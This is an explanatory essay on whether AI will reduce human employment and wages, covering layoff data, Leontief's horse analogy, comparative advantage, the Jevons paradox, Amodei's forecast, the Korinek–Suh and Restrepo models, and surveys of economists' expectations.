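Over-hiring explains only part of the shortfall. A company that hired two years' worth of staff in 2021 would stop hiring until its needs caught up, then return to its earlier path. This could not explain why employment is still 1.5 million below that path several years later. Higher interest rates could explain a lasting shortfall, because they make new projects less profitable. AI could too, especially since 2025. National totals cannot separate the two effects, because both would lead companies to hire fewer office workers at the same time.

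### Layoffs and what executives expect

Companies have attributed relatively few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Those jobs outnumber the layoffs, but they rarely suit graphic designers or customer service agents, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

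The finance chiefs and other executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to bring more job cuts in 2026, equivalent to about 502,000 jobs across the United States. That is only about 0.3 per cent of payroll jobs, but it averages about 42,000 a month, which matters when total employment is barely changing.

The forecast and Goldman's count measure different things. A company can cut a job by not replacing someone who resigns, which involves no layoff and nothing to announce. Executives may also overestimate how quickly they will act. Rike and Buchanan note that 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's previous survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent later said it had.

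Goldman's economists also find that companies tend to postpone job cuts made possible by technology until a recession. A profitable company can avoid the cost and bad feeling of layoffs by letting its staff take on more work. When sales fall, it has to save money and starts with the jobs that technology has made unnecessary. If sales recover, it does not need to refill them.

A low layoff rate in a growing economy is weak evidence that companies still need everyone they employ. Some of the additional work people have taken on since 2025 may be valuable enough to keep when sales fall, and some may be work that managers allowed because the staff were already there. Companies will have to decide which work to keep in the next recession. The number of people they rehire afterwards will be better evidence of how much lasting work AI has created than any figure from 2026.

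## Whether the past pattern holds if machines can also do the new work (1983–2026)

Whenever automation has added jobs, the extra output has needed people to produce it. Cheaper cloth sold in larger quantities, and the mills hired more workers to make it. In the earlier example, a firm that adds 15 projects to its original ten adds 7,500 hours of work, because each new project still takes people 500 hours. If AI could carry out the new projects from start to finish, the firm could add 50 of them without adding any paid work. Managers with a growth mindset would be right that the firm could attempt more, but the extra projects would create no jobs.

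### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses lost their place on farms to tractors.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. A growing economy had more goods to move, and horses did the work that machines could not, such as pulling ploughs and city carriages. Cars and tractors could do that work too, and by 1960 only about three million horses were left.

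Even in 1940, it was hard to tell from American farms how completely tractors would replace horses. Most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only five per cent had a tractor and neither animal, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Ten years later the horse population was 70 per cent below its peak.

Output per worker can also mislead. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that dividing a steady harvest by a falling number of horses makes each horse appear more productive every year, even as farmers replace horses with cheaper tractors. Likewise, output per engineer can rise at a firm that uses AI whether its engineers are becoming more valuable or less.

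Leontief thought people could avoid the fate of horses because they can reason and vote. He wanted the government to shorten the working week and support workers' incomes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own the machines. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil revenue, $1,884 each in 2014, and a government could do the same with profits from automation. But these ideas address income more than employment. Ownership is also very unequal, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest one per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014.

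Unlike horses, people can also learn new tasks. Young women who might once have become telephone operators became typists, for example. This ability has protected employment better than anything else so far, but it works only if there are tasks to learn that machines cannot soon do as cheaply. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that there always will be. They argue that new jobs recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of those steps, they may be able to do a new job as soon as it appears, and the reinstatement effect would disappear. This assumes that a machine that can do every step can also combine them reliably, which may not be true.

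### The case that people will still be needed

In the Andreessen Horowitz essay, George accuses people who predict mass unemployment from AI of the lump-of-labour fallacy. He argues that their prediction holds only if human wants and ideas stop growing just as intelligence becomes cheap. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed, but the more serious pessimists do not think that. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out, demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century but has created little work for horses. Open-ended wants guarantee that there will be more to do, but not that people will be the ones doing it.

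Academic optimists are more cautious. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks that demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless" and that AI could help restore middle-skilled jobs. Autor calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast.

A stronger argument is that many jobs are hard to divide between people and AI. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who could let AI build a model and make only the investment decision. The manager may still need to work through the model to understand its assumptions, or want an analyst who can answer questions about it. If people remain the slowest part of the work, their time becomes more valuable as the rest speeds up.

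Some customers also want a person to do the work. People go to plays and sporting events to see human ability, and regulars choose a bar partly for the company. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to survive, though they doubt there will be enough such work for everyone. Restrepo is more sceptical in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where he asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

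### Comparative advantage

Even if AI were better than people at everything, it could still be worth employing them because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one thing a worker gives up to produce another.

| | Reports per hour | Customer calls per hour | Reports given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
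| Employee | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 |

An office has one hour of an AI system's time, one hour of an employee's time, and two calls to answer. If the AI system takes the calls, it spends 12 minutes on them and 48 minutes writing 16 reports, while the employee writes one, for a total of 17. If the employee takes the calls, the AI system can write 20 reports. The employee is useful despite being worse at both jobs because the AI system's time is scarce.

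But an hour of the employee's work saves only 12 minutes of the AI system's time. If the office can rent as much AI as it likes for $100 an hour, it will pay the employee at most $20 an hour. If the price of AI falls to $10 an hour, it will pay at most $2 an hour. The employee still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, but may not be willing to work for that wage, and a minimum wage law may forbid it. The lower wage would hurt less if AI had also made everything else cheaper, but the price of housing depends partly on land, which AI cannot easily make more plentiful.

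Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed, but it does not guarantee them a good wage. It did not save horses, because an owner has no reason to keep a horse whose work is worth less than its feed.

### Which resource the Jevons paradox applies to

George also applies the Jevons paradox to AI, arguing that people will demand much more thinking as it becomes cheaper. That is probably true, but the extra demand may be for AI instead of people. In Jevons's case, better engines saved coal, and people then bought more coal. With AI, a company could save human labour and then buy more AI instead. For example, it could review more contracts as reviews become cheaper, but use AI for the extra reviews.

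| Who reviews the contracts | Contracts a year | Reviews by AI | Hours of lawyers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, at five hours each | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AI, with a lawyer spending an hour checking each | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| AI, with a lawyer spending an hour checking one in ten | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| AI alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

In the first step, the company uses less of lawyers' time on each contract but buys more of it overall, so the paradox holds for lawyers. In later steps, it holds only for AI. The company reviews more contracts at every step, but whether it needs more lawyers depends on how much of each review still takes a lawyer's time.

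One of George's examples has the same problem. He writes that cheap fossil fuels put whalers and woodchoppers out of business and also led to the invention of plastics. Demand for energy grew enormously, but that growth created very little demand for whalers.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known prediction that new work will not make up for the work lost to automation. According to Tawil, Amodei believes AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would bet against new jobs fully replacing those lost. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Amodei's 2025 forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

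Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier machines in speed and breadth. Earlier machines improved over decades and affected particular trades, so displaced workers could move to others. AI threatens junior jobs in many fields at once, and developers keep correcting the weaknesses that leave work for people. His argument depends on machines taking on new work faster than people can move into it, not on the amount of work being fixed.

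Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, far below Amodei's range, although his five-year forecast period has several years left. Like the optimists who sell AI, Amodei has a commercial interest, since a forecast that AI will soon do office work also advertises Anthropic's products. But such a forecast also invites regulation, so his commercial interest does not only favour making it.

### Wages when machines can do most tasks

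Economists have modelled what would happen if AI could do every task people can do, and they call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the simplest model, described in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines are perfect substitutes for people, so wages fall as the number of machines grows.

Korinek and Suh add the period before that point. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that progress steadily raises the level of difficulty machines can handle. All tasks are necessary, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines), L the amount of labour and A the general level of technology. With the elasticity of substitution they use in their simulations, 0.5,

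output = A ÷ (F² ÷ K + (1 − F)² ÷ L).

The formula holds until F reaches K ÷ (K + L). Beyond that, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine earns. Output is then A × (K + L). The table holds capital at 4.6 units per unit of labour, the simulations' starting value, and sets initial output and wages to 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
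|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 154 | 152 | 99% |
| 40% | 253 | 231 | 91% |
| 60% | 420 | 282 | 67% |
| 80% | 558 | 125 | 22% |
| 100% | 560 | 100 | 18% |

In the model, automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do, and those tasks are worth more when everything else is plentiful. Wages later fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks, and they reach their lowest level when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. Two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence about the next stage, because the model also predicts a long rise before the fall.

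In practice, the stock of capital would grow, because high returns lead owners to build more machines. More machines make people scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep growing in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, and collapse if it shrinks faster. If it shrinks by one per cent a year, output and wages both grow by about two per cent, much as they have in the past.

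In one simulation, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before that point. They end about 64 per cent below their starting level, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over most tasks but leaves some that are very hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

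The lump-of-labour objection does not apply to the model's conclusion, because people in the model always want to consume more and output never stops growing. A better objection is that the result depends on how the difficulty of human tasks is distributed, which nobody knows. In the model, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages can recover after a collapse if AI speeds up research. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so the model does not show which would be stronger. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

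### Restrepo and the cost of computing

Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He divides work into two kinds. The economy can keep growing only if bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, expands. It can grow without any expansion of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, the arts and academic economics.

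Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not reserve bottleneck work for people. If only people answered calls in the office example, each new AI system would increase the supply of reports but not the number of calls answered. If the office needed both in order to grow, it would eventually have to put some AI systems on calls too.

At that point, the wage for answering calls would equal the cost of the AI time it saves. Restrepo's general result is

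wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the person's work.

The cost of automation caps the wage for supplementary work that people still do alone, because employers would automate the work at any higher wage. Wages settle at a positive level, but output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work will never be automated because it is not important enough, though Fortune (2026) reported this as his firm position. Whether it happens depends on how much of today's work is supplementary. The jobs that were not automated would be familiar, but their pay would not keep up with economic growth.

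The result concerns the very long run, and Restrepo's figures can be used to estimate how far away that could be. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second. On these figures, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times that capacity. If AI computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 20 years to catch up, and only then would Restrepo's ceiling on labour's share fall to a half. If AI needed a hundredth of a brain's computing to do the same work, that would happen about seven years sooner.

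*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also questions the assumption that all work is similarly easy to automate. Moving around a cluttered room feels effortless to people but takes a machine far more computing than arithmetic does. If physical work needs far more computing than is available, people could keep doing it for a long time and labour would keep a share of income. This could be permanent only if some of the work were impossible to automate or computing power stopped growing.

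Restrepo proves that total wages would be higher with AGI than before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh mostly because the starting points differ. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages under full automation are no lower than wages with no machines. But today's workers already earn more than that because they work with a great deal of capital, so their wages could still fall a lot.

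Restrepo's proof assumes that a group of workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce as they did before. But they would need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies for both. Restrepo accepts that this weakens the argument, but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

### Three camps and what AI agents can do

Tawil sorts forecasters into three groups. The "alarmed", such as Amodei, expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and companies are slow to reorganise. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Tawil traces their disagreement to different expectations about how soon companies will be using capable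 AI and how many new jobs will follow.

The groups do not match the two mindsets about work. Someone can be alarmed and still believe that worthwhile work is unlimited, as Korinek and Suh's model shows. Someone patient may expect jobs to survive for now simply because AI cannot yet do them.

Tawil reports two results from March 2026 on what AI can do. Expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than professionals on 83 per cent of a set of work tasks, from a benchmark whose tasks take people seven hours on average. But the best AI system tested that month on longer freelance projects completed only about four per cent of them to a professional standard.

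By late 2026, AI agents could finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the March results probably understate what AI can do now.

A model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Tawil reports that Narayanan and Kapoor found OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier, despite rapid progress in what the models could do. Even if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, a person may have to check all of its work where mistakes are serious, and that checking is a bottleneck. Physical work is also harder to automate. Tawil writes that even people alarmed about automation expect construction and food service workers to keep their jobs for now.

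Predictions differ on how long these gaps will last. Tawil cites the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, who think closing them will take fundamentally new ideas, which may not come soon. Those who are alarmed expect more computing power and better training methods to be enough, and some think AI will speed up its own development.

### What economists expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of the economy under different rates of AI progress. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

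On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61 per cent. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than official forecasts. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the long time earlier technologies took to have an effect.

The survey's experts also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They expected annual growth of 3.5 per cent in that scenario, and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around ten million jobs. This loss is serious but much milder than the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

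Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better AI alone may therefore not resolve their disagreement.

The forecasts of how many people will work give little information about what they will earn. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone keeps working after wages collapse, so an economist could expect most adults to have jobs in 2050 but those jobs to pay badly.
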